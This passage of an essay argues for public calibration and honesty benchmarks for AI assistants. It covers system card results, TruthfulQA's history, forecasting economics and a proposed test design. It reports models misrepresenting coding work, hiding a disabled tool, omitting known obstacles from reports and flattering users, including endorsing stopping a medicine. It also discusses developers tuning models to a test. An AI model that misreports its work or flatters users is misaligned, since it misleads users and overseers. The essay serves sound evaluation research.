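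A year later, OpenAI changed the test again. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates can't be compared with those for ordinary ChatGPT traffic in 2025. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also covers only cases flagged by users.

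OpenAI does test some forms of honesty directly. For one test in the Astra card, it gave models tasks that needed a web search and disabled the search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. But progress didn't continue on every such measure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the November models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

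According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview counts calibration as part of honesty. Calibration here means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A company can have this goal for its model's behaviour without publishing a number that outsiders could compare.

xAI has done the most to publish such a number, by reporting the fall in Grok's calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*. This is the best fit so far with what the proposal predicts: an outside benchmark defined a calibration measure, a major developer reported it in an official document, and the figure improved a lot. But some of the improvement may only reflect more right answers, and nothing xAI has published shows that the benchmark led it to change its training. To show that, researchers would need a statement from people at the company, or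 a pattern in which the measures that appear on public leaderboards improve faster than similar ones that don't.

### Whether improvements reach users

A company can release an update even when its own published results show that the update makes the product less accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI finished a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, that was meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made factual errors more often than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

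The new version still made fewer errors than the August model, and many users benefit from shorter answers, so OpenAI may have judged the trade-off worthwhile. The public measurements didn't prevent the change, though, and they were hard to use because OpenAI gave the error rates only in a chart. The change mainly affected people who don't pay, since Plus and Pro subscribers normally use a different model, so a good score for a company's best model is weak evidence of what its free users get.

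OpenAI reacted very differently to criticism in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Users had shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one wrote on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs up.

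So public attention can change a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. In this case the attention came from a few striking conversations that anyone could understand, and no leaderboard was involved. An average calibration error of 0.11 is unlikely to have the same effect. A test might attract more notice if it also published specific failures, such as events that an assistant called almost certain but that never happened.

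### What happened to TruthfulQA

An older benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021), shows how much a public score can achieve. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception, which a model that imitates human writing will tend to repeat. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, so it seemed that developers would have to work on the problem deliberately.

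Developers quickly adopted TruthfulQA. OpenAI reported results for InstructGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta did so for Llama 2. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, added the test to its Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave many smaller developers a reason to care about it. Scores rose. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but that it improved greatly with post-training. Chat training raised the largest Llama 2 model's share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 50% to 64%.

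This record supports the idea that developers will adopt an honesty-related benchmark and report it for years. It's weaker evidence that the benchmark made models more truthful, because developers had many other reasons to do the same post-training. For example, they would want to keep a business assistant from repeating superstitions even if no one published the score.

TruthfulQA then lost much of its value. Its questions and answers had been online since 2021 and could easily have ended up in training data. The multiple-choice version was also flawed. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules based on the wording of the options could pick the right one 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a corrected version, but Hugging Face had already dropped the test from its leaderboard in 2024.

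A forecasting test avoids the first problem because its questions are always about new events, but it may still have the second. For example, if most questions on a forecasting platform resolve No, a developer can gain points by training its model to lean towards No, which would mislead people who ask the model about other things.

Another weakness of the original scoring was that it counted a model as fully truthful if it answered "I have no comment" to every question, so Lin and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were. Calibration needs a companion measure for the same reason, since a forecaster who always gives the base rate has no calibration error.

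### Objections

One objection to forecasting rankings is that a company can improve its tournament entry without improving its chatbot. The main remedy is to test the chatbot itself. Work on the entry could still help the chatbot, though, because a developer with a good forecasting system could train its chatbot to imitate the system's answers with little extra research. A ranking of forecasting systems may therefore make the chatbot's calibration easier to improve without giving the company a reason to improve it.

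A harder problem is that users may like confident answers. People usually judge an answer long before they can check whether a forecast came true, so "this will probably work, but I'm only 60% sure" may get fewer approving clicks than "this will work". Public scores reward calibrated answers, but they probably influence developers less than the ratings of millions of users do. The best counterargument is that companies don't always maximise approval. OpenAI made Luna less flattering in October 2026 even though flattery had pleased people before. Customers who lose money when a confident answer is wrong, such as law firms, also have more reason to value an honest 60% than someone asking out of curiosity.

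Others may think public scores unnecessary because good forecasts are already worth money. Suppose a trader correctly believes an event has probability p, and contracts that pay $1 if it happens cost m dollars. Ignoring fees, the fastest average growth rate that the trader can achieve by betting is

growth per bet = p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This growth rate is also the expected difference between the trader's log score and the market's. With p at 70% and m at $0.60, it is about 0.022, or 2.2% per bet. Markets therefore reward accuracy at exactly the same rate as this proper score. But if the trader publishes the forecast first and the price moves to $0.70, the growth rate falls to zero. A trading firm therefore profits from keeping a good forecast private. It can also correct the model's numbers itself, so it doesn't need the model to state them well. Demand from traders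 gives developers a reason to build accurate forecasters, but very little reason to make a public chatbot report its uncertainty honestly.

Companies that buy forecasts for their own planning are more like ordinary users, because they read the stated number and act on it. They could ask suppliers for calibration records, but their suppliers are mostly specialised forecasting companies, and improvements to those companies' systems don't automatically reach chatbots.

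Another concern is that rewarding forecasting makes AI more capable in general. A system that predicts events well can also plan well, which may be dangerous if its goals are bad. In an August 2024 essay, Finnveden responds by separating abilities that help people understand the world, such as forecasting and policy analysis, from those that help build new technology. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it's good for the first group to advance ahead of the second. He thinks the two can be separated because work on technology usually gives faster feedback and suits precise mathematical models, while understanding the world draws on messier and more political evidence.

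I think the distinction between calibration and discrimination gives a better answer. Improving discrimination makes a model more powerful because it requires knowing more about what will happen, while improving calibration mostly changes the probabilities the model attaches to what it already knows. Companies also have many commercial reasons to improve discrimination, but few of their customers ask for calibration, so a public test can make more difference to calibration.

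A ranking by Brier score already rewards calibration to some extent. Liptay and colleagues tested four models in early 2026. With perfect calibration, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have tied Claude Opus 4.6 for first place, and GPT-5.4 would have beaten Gemini's actual score. When scores are this close, better calibration can move a model up about one place, and it is the easiest way to gain one.

Finally, developers may improve their models only on the test. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time so that companies can't tune their models to one set of measures. But when the methods change, nobody can tell whether a change in a score comes from the model or the method. Evaluators could keep half of the measures fixed to show the trend and change the other half without notice. If a model improves only on the fixed half, its developer has probably tuned it to those measures.

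### A test built for this purpose

No existing test was designed to show how well an ordinary assistant reports its uncertainty to its users. A test designed for that purpose would differ from the existing ones in several ways.

Evaluators would question the product through a normal account with the default settings. They would test free and paid versions separately, because companies often use different models for them. They would also record the date of every answer. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna after 22 days, less than half the time ForecastBench waits before it lists a new entry, so a score based on questions that take long to resolve might describe a model that is no longer available. Questions that resolve within a week or two would help, as would factual questions that evaluators can check at once.

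Evaluators would have to keep market prices out of the test. This is harder with a finished product than with a bare model, because the product can search the web and evaluators can't control what it finds. They would need to write their own questions about events that no prediction market covers, and not publish them until the answers are in.

Whoever runs the test should publish calibration separately from accuracy. Here are hypothetical results for two assistants that answered the same questions, 40% of which resolved Yes.

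| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (the same for both) | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Typical gap between stated and observed | 14 points | 4 points |

A has the better Brier score because its forecasts better separate events that happen from those that don't, but someone who needs to take a stated 80% at face value would be better off with B. The Brier scores alone wouldn't show this. The breakdown would also show A's developer and customers that recalibrating the model's stated probabilities could, on its own, improve its score from 0.180 to 0.160. Ranking models by Brier score and printing the typical gap alongside it would keep a developer from winning with a model that only states base rates.

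Evaluators would need many questions to detect calibration errors. Suppose an assistant assigns 80% to events that happen 75% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this error at the usual significance level, they would need roughly 500 independent forecasts at that confidence level alone. About 130 would be enough for a ten-point error. Evaluators who run a small test should therefore report wide margins of error and avoid ranking products that they can't tell apart.

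Most people don't ask chatbots for percentages, so the test should also cover ordinary conversation. Evaluators could ask "Will the strike be over by Friday?" and have several readers judge what probability the reply conveys. If readers take "very likely" to mean 90% but the assistant says 70% when asked for a number, its wording overstates its estimate by 20 points. Forethought proposes penalising hedges that hide what the speaker is committed to. This method would expose them because readers would disagree widely about what a vague reply meant. If the assistant refuses to estimate, evaluators could score it as if it had given the base rate for similar questions, so that refusing earns no credit for knowledge. Evaluators could also publish the refusal rate.

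Evaluators could also test for motivated misreports, which an average score can hide. They could ask about a start-up's chances twice, once neutrally and once as its hopeful founder. They could also describe an invented safety problem at an AI company and change only the company's name, to see whether the assistant gives its own developer better odds. The problem should be invented because, in real events, two companies may face different risks.

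Evaluators could also directly measure how an assistant affects its users. In his August 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests testing whether people answer questions better or worse after discussing the subject with an AI. For forecasts, evaluators would ask volunteers for a probability, let half of them consult the assistant, and then ask everyone again. Once the outcomes were known, they would compare how much each group's Brier scores had changed. An assistant that gives good probabilities might still leave people overconfident if its explanations are too persuasive. This would be the most expensive part of the test, so evaluators might run it once a year on the few most popular products.

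Once the questions have resolved, the organisers should release the full record, including the exact wording, the replies, the product versions and the scoring code. Outsiders could then find mistakes like the apparent mix-up over Yes and No in KalshiBench, and journalists could quote the assistants' most confident errors. Companies should be able to report mistakes but not choose which of their results appear. Otherwise, a developer could test ten versions in private and publish the best, which could easily make its model look better calibrated than it is.
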